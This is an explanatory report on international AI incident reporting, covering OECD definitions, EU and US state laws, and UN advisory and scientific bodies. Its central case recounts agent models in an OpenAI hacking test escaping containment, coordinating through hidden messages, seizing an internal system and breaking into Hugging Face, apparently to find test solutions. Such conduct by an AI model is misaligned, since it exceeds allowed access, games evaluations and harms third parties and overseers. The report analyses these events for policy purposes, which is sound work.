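# Incident reporting in proposed UN and IAEA-style bodies for artificial intelligence

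## What is an AI incident report, and who receives one today?

An incident report is an account of an event in which a technology caused or nearly caused harm, given to someone who can act on it. Airlines and nuclear plants have filed such reports for decades, and governments pass some of them on to international organisations. Incident reporting for artificial intelligence (AI) is only beginning. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain serious events, but no government has to report them to an international body.

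Several international bodies for AI have been set up since 2023, and others have been proposed. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) worked from 2023 to 2024 and published recommendations for governing AI internationally. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026), or the Panel, is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 to inform policy without prescribing it. The same resolution, 79/325, created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments and others. The United Nations scheduled its first session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Proposals for an international AI agency with its own staff and powers often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear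 material to detect diversion to weapons.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The vocabulary comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Experts and government officials argued over the terms for more than 18 months before they appeared in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The wording is also in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of a listed kind. The list covers:

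- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is the same sort of event with the harm still outstanding: it "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

A near miss is a hazard that was already on its way to causing harm when luck or a late intervention stopped it. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients. If the software ranks a patient too low and treatment comes too late, that is an incident. If a nurse spots the error in time, it is a near miss. A fault that engineers find before the hospital installs the software is a hazard but hardly a near miss. An earlier OECD paper on how other industries use these words treated near misses and hazards as separate categories. For reporting,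 the distinction between both of these and actual harm matters more, because many legal duties start only once harm has occurred.

There is less agreement on what a report should contain. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adopt while keeping their own rules on how to respond. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission tries to align its incident monitoring with this framework where it can. Binding law can require much less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the American state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They list many details that a regulator would want after a serious event at an AI company but that a date and summary would not provide. These include how secure the test environment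 was, what pressures the task put on the model, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, how long it took to notice, and how quickly it warned the people affected.

### What a report is for

The right length, deadline and readership for a report depend on how the recipient will use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and lists seven features on which such systems differ, including the policy goal, who submits and who receives reports, how enforceable the duty to report is, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. An international body needs to distinguish four goals.

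A warning has to reach people while they can still protect themselves, even if many details are missing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

Learning from patterns calls for almost the opposite. The collector can learn little from one report, so it needs many, including reports of near misses, with enough technical detail to compare causes. A delay of some weeks does little harm, and reports can often omit names. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and pool some of their reports. Fear of punishment does do harm, because a company that expects a fine for every admission has good reason to look less hard for problems.

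Holding someone responsible for an incident requires the name of the company, a record of who knew what on which day, and an authority that can demand documents. A reporting system meant for learning from incidents can work without any of these, so the two goals conflict when one office pursues both. The European Commission has tried to reduce this conflict by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, the Commission can also fine the companies that send the reports.

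The remaining goal is to check that states keep an agreement. It would arise if governments promised one another limits or precautions on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies build. A report would then be a declaration by a party with an interest in looking compliant, so its readers would need verification, a check by someone other than the reporter that the declaration is true and complete. The IAEA verifies states' declarations through safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. Safeguards are not an accident-reporting system, which is easy to forget in discussions of "an IAEA for AI".

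### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Events in mid-2026 tested the existing arrangements. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. They got out and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI had not intended any of this. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part with its safeguards reduced.

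Two months earlier, in May, agents had begun leaving one another messages in a shared internal system, according to OpenAI's technical report, and by 26 May some of them had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the shared system. They took the system offline, and on 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its developer, JFrog. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories.

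Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI, its source, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, removed the attacker from its systems and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised a further alert about its test environment. Its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and worked out that the two companies were probably looking at the same event. That was nine days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had first seen agents misbehaving.

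OpenAI published a first account on 21 July and added to it over the following week. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the owners of the services. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. The long technical report followed on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, presents the findings of an outside team that spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

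The case involved other jurisdictions even though OpenAI, which lost control, and Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, are both American companies. OpenAI had to deal with the European Commission because it sells its models in the European Union. The safety filters of commercial American models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so the company turned to GLM-5.2. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* identifies GLM-5.2 as a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

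Under the OECD's definitions, the break-in of 11 to 13 July is an incident because it harmed another company's property. Most of the earlier events are hazards. The discovery of 5 July looks very much like a near miss, because agents had seized an internal system and responders shut it down while Hugging Face's production systems were still intact. A duty to report near misses would have applied then, several days before the harm. OpenAI records one outside notice from those days, which went to JFrog and concerned a software flaw. The notice would have helped JFrog repair its product, but a government would not have learned from it that a company's agents were working together to get out of a test.

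### Who receives reports now

In an international system, a company would report an incident to a national authority, the government office responsible for such reports. The state would then send an international body a notification, a formal report of the event due within a set time. The first step already exists in a few places, with different rules in each.

In the European Union, the main recipient of incident reports is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a potential for large-scale harm, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets this deadline at five days for a cybersecurity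 breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that make decisions about people's jobs or credit, with reports going to national authorities.

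Besides reports from companies, the AI Office can receive information through a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for complaints from the public, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

At the end of July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the Commission "bilaterally" about the Hugging Face incident before going public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official said the same of Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during its own tests. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and published on 21 July, so if the official's account is right, the Commission learned of it within about a day. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to tell the Commission. Bastians and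 Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the incident reportable, while others doubt that the duty covers a model still in testing. By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Two other OpenAI cases illustrate how uneven formal reporting still is. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of a security incident called "RubyGems" but had no formal report on it. OpenAI did file a formal report about a dormant German-language wiki that its agents had taken over and used to exchange messages, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Outside researchers had discovered the takeover, and The Next Web concluded that a duty to report is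 of little use when the company has not noticed the incident.

The best-known American law is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from the public records act and provides for sharing them with the governor, state agencies and the federal government. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

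Under this definition, California was not entitled to a report on the Hugging Face break-in. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so state offices are left to do the work of a national authority. For official information about incidents, the federal government depends on reports passed on by states, criminal investigations such as the one Hugging Face invited with its complaint, and voluntary disclosures by companies.

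Incident reports currently go no further than the national authority. The EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the Union once they have agreed on how to protect it, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to make use of this. Such an exchange between two regulators who trust each other would be useful, but it would leave out every government without an agreement. California's list of permitted recipients includes no one beyond the federal government. At the UN, the Panel writes scientific assessments and thematic briefs on new developments, and the Global Dialogue is a meeting. Neither receives notifications from states.

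The closest thing to an international collection of AI incidents is the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, but nobody files reports with it. It gathers cases from public sources, chiefly news coverage, and publishes short machine-written summaries with a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views. Its coverage of the Hugging Face break-in shows how far it is from a reporting system. The monitor has at least three entries on the break-in: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*. Each follows a different wave of press stories, so a tally of entries would count one event at least three times. The earliest entry is dated 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in.

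## Did the UN's 2024 advisory report propose collecting incident reports?

The report proposed that governments could share some incidents at a twice-yearly meeting. No government or company would have had to report any, and no UN office would have received reports. Nine months earlier, the same advisers had gone further and named incident reporting among the functions that international institutions should perform for AI.

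The UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 for 12 months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and they served in a personal capacity. They wrote their interim report in under two months and their final report in under three. Both reports represent a majority consensus, so a member may disagree with any particular line.

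### Function 6 of the interim report

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, as the law professor David Kaye noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) lists seven functions in order of institutional "hardness", roughly how much authority over states and companies each would need. The softest is regular scientific assessment and the hardest is compliance with norms. Function 6, the second hardest, is "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response".

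The Advisory Body justified Function 6 on the grounds that AI tools cross borders easily. It pointed to easier access to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and the rapid spread of harmful information by bots, and it would not rule out "rogue AI escaping control". It saw a need for a global capability to "monitor, report, and rapidly respond to systemic vulnerabilities and disruptions to international stability". In the OECD's terms, a systemic vulnerability is closer to a hazard than to an incident, so the function covered more than harm that had already happened.

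In its only sentence on how reporting would work, the interim report suggests that reporting frameworks could take inspiration from the IAEA's practices "for mutual reassurance on nuclear safety and nuclear security" and from the World Health Organization (WHO) "on disease surveillance". The nuclear precedent is the IAEA's work on safety and security rather than its safeguards. Mutual reassurance keeps governments confident that their neighbours have dangerous facilities under control, while disease surveillance is meant to catch an outbreak early enough to contain it. The Advisory Body did not choose between these purposes, and it left open who would report, to whom and how soon. It deliberately addressed functions before institutions and proposed no single model at that stage.

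A table at the end of the interim report divides the seven functions into 15 smaller tasks and gives an estimated setup time for each. Incident reporting is not one of them. The nearest equivalent is "information sharing mechanisms that respect commercial and national security information", which appears under enforcement, alongside dispute resolution and liability. A company's account of its own failure would therefore have been in the same category as the process for holding it liable. Existing reporting systems try to avoid this conflict between learning and blame. Enforcement, emergency response and verification each had an estimate of 36 months, the longest in the table, so governments that started at once would have finished in December 2026.

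The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident fits the interim report's concern about AI escaping control fairly well, but fits the report's stated scope less well. Agents broke into one company's systems and a few accounts elsewhere, which would count as a disruption to international stability only on a generous reading. On 5 July, responders found that agents had seized an internal OpenAI system. That discovery would have fit the scope better, as a "systemic vulnerability", because other companies were running similar agents.

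### The seven recommendations of the final report

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* replaced the earlier list of functions with seven recommendations. The Advisory Body still gave the detection of incidents that span several jurisdictions as one reason for global governance, but only one recommendation mentions incidents.

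The report's second recommendation is for a policy dialogue on AI governance that would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One of its four purposes would be to "share voluntarily significant AI incidents that stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies". The requirement that agencies were stretched is awkward, because a government could share an incident only by admitting that its own agencies had struggled. It also makes the threshold depend on the strength of the state, so the same failure might qualify in a small country but not in a large one.

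The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified. The two companies did most of the emergency work themselves, and California's Office of Emergency Services did not even consider the event reportable under state law. A meeting every six months would have been useless as a warning anyway, because the whole episode lasted nine days, from the break-in to OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. It could have been useful for comparing lessons afterwards, if the American government had enough information and wanted to share it.

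The recommendation lists incident sharing as a purpose of the dialogue from its launch, but elsewhere in the report the Advisory Body wrote that the dialogue could become a suitable forum for it "over time". That passage repeats the IAEA and WHO precedents almost word for word, but applies them to a meeting instead of a standing global capability. The Advisory Body also suggested policy workshops on several unsettled questions, including the threshold for tracking and reporting AI incidents.

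The report's first recommendation was a scientific panel that would write an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues such as new risks. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI expected the panel to gather and translate existing research, and not necessarily to do its own, so an ad hoc report could have discussed an incident that was already public. The panel would offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas, and the Advisory Body hoped AI companies would share more information. But the mandate includes no way for a company or government to send the panel a confidential report, and it requires no one to answer the panel's questions.

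The sixth recommendation, a global AI data framework, covers the texts, images and records from which developers train AI models, not reports of failures. The framework would set principles for where training data come from and how people may use them. It would also support data trusts, in which trustees control access on behalf of the owners, and marketplaces for anonymised data.

The report's seventh recommendation was an AI office in the UN Secretariat. This would have been the natural place for an incident desk, because it was the only one of the seven proposals that would have had permanent civil servants close to the Secretary-General. The Advisory Body wanted the office to be "light and agile", and to support the other bodies, keep in touch with companies and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General. A list of possible work for its first year includes a taxonomy of governance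 risks, a review of AI policies around the world and a map of stakeholders. The list also includes quarterly reports to member states on the office's own progress.

The remaining recommendations were an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and capacity building, and a global fund. None of the three would have collected incident reports. The standards exchange could have helped indirectly by keeping a register of definitions, since countries cannot easily compare reports if they define incidents differently.

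### The agency that the Advisory Body did not recommend

The Advisory Body's terms of reference included considering a new international agency for AI. It did so at the end of the final report and decided not to recommend one for the time being. This passage contains the clearest description of an incident-reporting function in either report. An agency's possible tasks, it suggests, could include:

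- developing standards and norms for AI safety
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law
- "receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuses, and reporting on serious breaches"
- verifying that states and others comply with international obligations
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents
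- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses of AI

Such an institution would have "monitoring, reporting, verification, and enforcement powers". The Advisory Body could imagine an international office that receives incident reports, but only as part of an organisation that also investigates and enforces. It did not discuss whether companies would report candidly to such an organisation.

The Advisory Body gave several reasons for not proposing an agency with these powers. Its consultations had shown that the case for one "has not been made thus far" and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some respondents to its interim report had also said that treaty obligations would have to come before any institution for monitoring, reporting or enforcement. Finally, the Advisory Body wanted to propose what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

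The Advisory Body also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials, and states control much of the infrastructure. AI, it said, has an extremely wide range of applications, and its strongest capabilities are spread across companies and states. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, but it expected AI weapons to be neither. It also considered civil aviation and shipping imperfect models, because their regulators can separate civilian uses from military ones and most countries already have national authorities that apply the international rules.

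These objections apply more strongly to inspection than to reporting. An inspector needs to know what to look for and where, whereas a company that has just lost control of its agents knows where it happened. The lack of national authorities is the more serious obstacle for incident reports, because an international body would depend on those authorities to receive companies' reports and pass them on.

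The treaty argument is also weaker for reporting than for enforcement. A treaty would be needed to oblige states to report or admit inspectors, but an office could accept voluntary reports without one. The Advisory Body itself described the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as producing common rules and monitoring compliance without a treaty. Countries that ignore the Task Force's recommendations damage their reputations.

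The refusal was explicitly provisional, because member states might need a stronger institution if risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". The Advisory Body named three possible thresholds: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024. It warned that waiting for a threat to appear might mean responding too late, and suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime and that the scientific panel commission research. Member states would decide whether to start a formal process.

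Events in 2026 came close to meeting two of these thresholds. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment more than once, and Hugging Face could not at first tell whose model had attacked it. However, OpenAI eventually stopped the agents and traced the attack to its own test, so a government that opposed an agency could fairly argue that the systems could be contained and traced. The report does not say how many such near misses would amount to a "prospect". Experts monitoring AI would also have trouble counting near misses if companies did not report them to the UN.

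### What reached the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among UN member states on digital cooperation. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In its section on AI, governments committed to establishing an independent scientific panel and to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings. These commitments correspond to the Advisory Body's first two recommendations.

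Governments took up the other recommendations less fully. They called on standards organisations to work together and promised to support AI capacity in developing countries. Instead of creating a global fund, they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing. They assigned data governance to a working group under an existing UN commission. In place of the AI office, they requested a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology generally.

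The Compact includes neither the voluntary sharing of incidents nor an agency to receive reports. It commits governments to hold a dialogue but does not list incidents among the dialogue's subjects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, later set the detailed terms for both the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

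The final report appeared only three days before governments adopted the Compact, which they had negotiated at length, so the Compact is not evidence that they read the proposal on incidents and rejected it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, notes that the Compact's wording became vaguer over successive revisions to secure broad consensus. This may help explain why the Compact contains so little operational detail, though the foundation was describing the Compact as a whole, not its AI provisions.

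### Why the proposal shrank

The Advisory Body said in its final report that states did not want an expensive agency and that the case for one was missing. These reasons do not fully explain the change, because Function 6 could have taken a cheaper form, such as a confidential register of voluntary reports kept by two or three officials in the proposed AI office. The Advisory Body did not say whether it had considered this. It grouped "reporting" with verification and enforcement as one of the harder functions, which suggests that objections to those powers may have counted against reporting as well.

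The Advisory Body wrote that respondents had largely confirmed the need for the functions at the global level, and some wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, asked for a UN AI Observatory that would advance the science of evaluating such models.

Participants at a workshop in London on 28 February 2024 raised more specific doubts about Function 6. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held the workshop with the Advisory Body and a British research programme. Those attending included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, academics, officials and campaigners. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing views to individuals, and the Society's staff submitted it to the Advisory Body as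 feedback.

The participants saw an important role for the UN in defining and monitoring incidents, but they found the proposal unclear. It did not define an AI-specific incident or specify whether near misses counted. A self-driving car crash, for instance, could fall to a transport regulator as much as to an AI body. It was also unclear what reporting to the UN would lead to. The summary suggests that strengthening existing regulators in fields such as health might do more good than creating separate AI reporting structures. It also suggests that a UN body could pass on knowledge to those who respond to emergencies instead of leading the response itself. The summary recommends anonymous channels and incentives for companies to share near misses, particularly those involving frontier models.

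The final report is consistent with some of this advice. It replaces a global response capability with an exchange of experience, and it leaves reporting thresholds to a workshop. Five members of the Advisory Body took part in the London discussion, one of them as chair, so the criticism reached the Advisory Body. Any influence it had can only be inferred, because the final report does not mention the London discussion in connection with incidents. The report's recommendations omit the suggestions about anonymity and near misses, which would have made a voluntary system more useful.

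Incident reporting may also have been a low priority from the start. The United Nations' press release announcing the interim report listed "monitoring risks and coordinating emergency response" but omitted the words about incidents that came between those two phrases in the report. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the press release for the final report, also describes the policy dialogue without mentioning incidents. In the final report's diagram of the earlier functions, the sixth is "Reporting and peer review", which suggests governments commenting on one another's policies. Participants in the London workshop had already complained that the interim report's diagram did not match its text on this point, but the Advisory Body kept the label.

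## Can the UN's scientific panel collect or use incident data?

The Panel can use incident data that others have published, but it has no mandate to collect any. Governments asked it to review research and gave it no new money from the UN budget and no authority over companies. Within those limits, it has already assessed one incident, the Hugging Face break-in, and that assessment is the best evidence so far of what a scientific panel can add to incident reporting.

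### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel's main task is to write scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Because the research must already exist, someone else has to gather incident data first and, in practice, publish it. A report that only a company and its regulator have read hardly counts as research. A published investigation of an incident comes closer, and the Panel has treated one as evidence.

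The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year, including thematic briefs on any subjects it thinks necessary. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. This schedule is far too slow for warnings. The briefs are more flexible, because the Panel can start one after an incident without asking governments first.

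Everything the Panel writes for governments has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may explain how a reporting system works and how good the evidence for it is, but it should not tell governments to set one up. An article in Tech Policy Press faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, data and frontier AI, but it left them out largely because the resolution requires it to be non-prescriptive. In practice, the line between explaining and recommending is not always clear. In its Preliminary Report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote of "a need to build preparedness" for AI agents, which comes close to a recommendation.

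The resolution neither provides for confidential reports nor forbids them. The Panel may "consult informally with external experts", so an engineer at an AI company could presumably tell its members about an incident. But the resolution contains no rules for keeping the account secret, no protection for the engineer and no office to store documents. The Panel would also struggle to use the account, because readers could not check a finding based on a private conversation. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution excludes only UN employees from membership, so a company that told the Panel about an incident in confidence might be telling a competitor's employees.

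The Panel has no power to demand information, and neither governments nor companies have a duty to answer its questions. The only paragraph addressed to the private sector encourages it to support the Panel and the Dialogue, including through voluntary contributions that are made public, but does not mention data.

Even a voluntary register of incidents would need permanent staff to receive reports, ask follow-up questions and remove duplicates. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and the UN has to provide their secretariat from existing resources. The General Assembly may reconsider these terms, along with those of the Dialogue, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

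### The climate panel and its measurements

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the model for a body of this kind. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to assess climate science for governments. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) lists three areas where the IPCC might use AI in its own work: identifying literature, assessing it and communicating the results. The IPCC does not measure the climate itself, so measurement is not among these areas.

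National weather services, space agencies and research institutes measure the climate with ground stations, balloons, ocean buoys and satellites. The World Meteorological Organization coordinates common standards, so researchers can compare temperature readings from Kenya and Norway. Scientists analyse the readings and publish their results, which the IPCC then assesses. The arrangement works because the measuring network is older and much larger than the IPCC.

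Data on greenhouse gas emissions are a closer parallel for AI incidents because the information comes from those responsible. Governments submit inventories of their emissions under the UN climate convention. The IPCC does not collect these inventories, but it writes the methods governments use to compile them. The AI Panel could similarly develop methods for describing and counting incidents, which governments could choose to adopt. Member states would have to request this work, and in July the Panel said it was ready for new tasks from them.

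The comparison has limits because much of what happens in an AI company's test environment is recorded only in the company's own logs. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission, and satellites can detect some methane leaks that operators have not reported. An outside network could observe some effects of AI on the public, but it could not have seen OpenAI's agents leaving one another messages in May.

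The Panel described the beginnings of a network for "continuous measurement", meaning the tracking of AI systems after their release. It named three sources, all incomplete: anonymised data on how people use AI, incident reports, and outcomes that users report. Developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and they cannot see how people use open models that anyone can download. For incident reports, the Panel mentioned two public databases and the European Union's coming reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems. It added that expanding such databases would follow established practice in other high-risk industries.

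### What public incident databases miss

The Panel's Preliminary Report cites databases belonging to the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a single sentence and takes no figures from either. That was probably wise, because neither database can show how often AI systems fail.

The OECD's monitor draws mainly on news coverage. MIT's tracker takes cases from the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit, and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. Anyone can submit a case to the database, usually with a link to a published account, and editors decide whether to accept it. The OECD and MIT collections therefore overlap in their source material, which is mostly journalism. If both show a rise in voice-cloning fraud, one only weakly confirms the other.

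Journalists can report only what someone has noticed and disclosed. In June 2026 a database built on news would have contained nothing about OpenAI's agents, and it would not have included the near miss of 5 July until OpenAI described it. The Panel had the same difficulty. On 1 July it warned of growing evidence that AI agents were violating their instructions, and gave an example from laboratory tests. At that time, ten days before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's logs already contained a much better example.

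The number of entries also depends on what editors find interesting. A small failure at a famous company gets more coverage than a serious one at an obscure supplier. When the press pays more attention to AI, the count can rise even if the technology has become no more dangerous. The count can also fall without the technology becoming safer, once a type of failure is so common that newspapers stop covering it.

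There is also no reliable denominator for incident counts. A thousand reports of bad medical advice from chatbots would be alarming if ten thousand people had asked for advice, but much less so if a hundred million had. The companies hold the usage figures, so a better collection of news stories would not solve the problem.

Language and geography also skew the record. The Panel observed that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. In one of its examples, from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel knew of this error from published research on translation. If the same mistake harmed a patient in a rural clinic, the family might never learn that software had played a part, and an international news agency would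 be unlikely to hear of it, so a database built from press reports could miss it.

For some harms, the Panel already has better sources than press reports. Its account of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot comes from his mother's testimony to the US Congress. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a hotline and assessed more than 8,000 such images and videos in 2025.

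At the Global Dialogue in July, Panel member Sonia Livingstone referred to another reporting channel, the American CyberTipline. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) quotes her as saying that its reports of AI-generated abuse material are "rising exponentially". American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it. Livingstone could use the trend without reading confidential reports because another organisation receives them and publishes totals. A rising total may partly reflect better detection or more diligent companies, so it still needs interpretation, which a scientific panel can provide. Frontier AI companies have no equivalent place to report that their agents have escaped from a test.

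The Panel gets much of its information about frontier models from the companies that build them. For example, its July account of dangerous hacking capabilities cites publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which had used Anthropic's model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The Panel acknowledged this dependence, writing that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent assessment the assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

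### Evidence gaps and the military limit

The Preliminary Report ends with examples of subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity and economic growth
- jobs
- malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state actors
- energy, water and other environmental effects
- the global AI supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and societies

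The Panel's list does not include incident data, but the Panel offered the list as a set of examples, so the omission does not mean that it considered the existing data adequate. Better incident data would help with at least two of the listed items. On individuals and societies, the Panel complained that it had only snapshots, such as case studies and documented harms, without a cumulative trajectory. A consistent series of incident reports would supply part of that trajectory. On governance instruments, a natural test of a safety rule is whether incidents become rarer or milder after it takes effect.

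The Panel wrote that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless governments update their statistical systems and developers give those systems more access. It did not make an equivalent point about access to incident records. The closest it came was in a passage on agents, where it wrote that incident-reporting frameworks "need to account for attribution and operational control". Attribution means establishing whose system caused an event, which Hugging Face had not done when it published its first notice. Operational control means knowing who was in a position to stop the event.

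The Panel's remit also excludes military AI, and this exclusion grew stricter during negotiations on the resolution. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied the phrase to the resolution itself. The fourth revision, of 17 July 2025, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly kept that wording. Although the sentence is in the preamble, the Panel treats it as a firm boundary. The Preliminary Report excludes military applications, autonomous weapons, and malicious uses of chemical and biological technology in the military domain.

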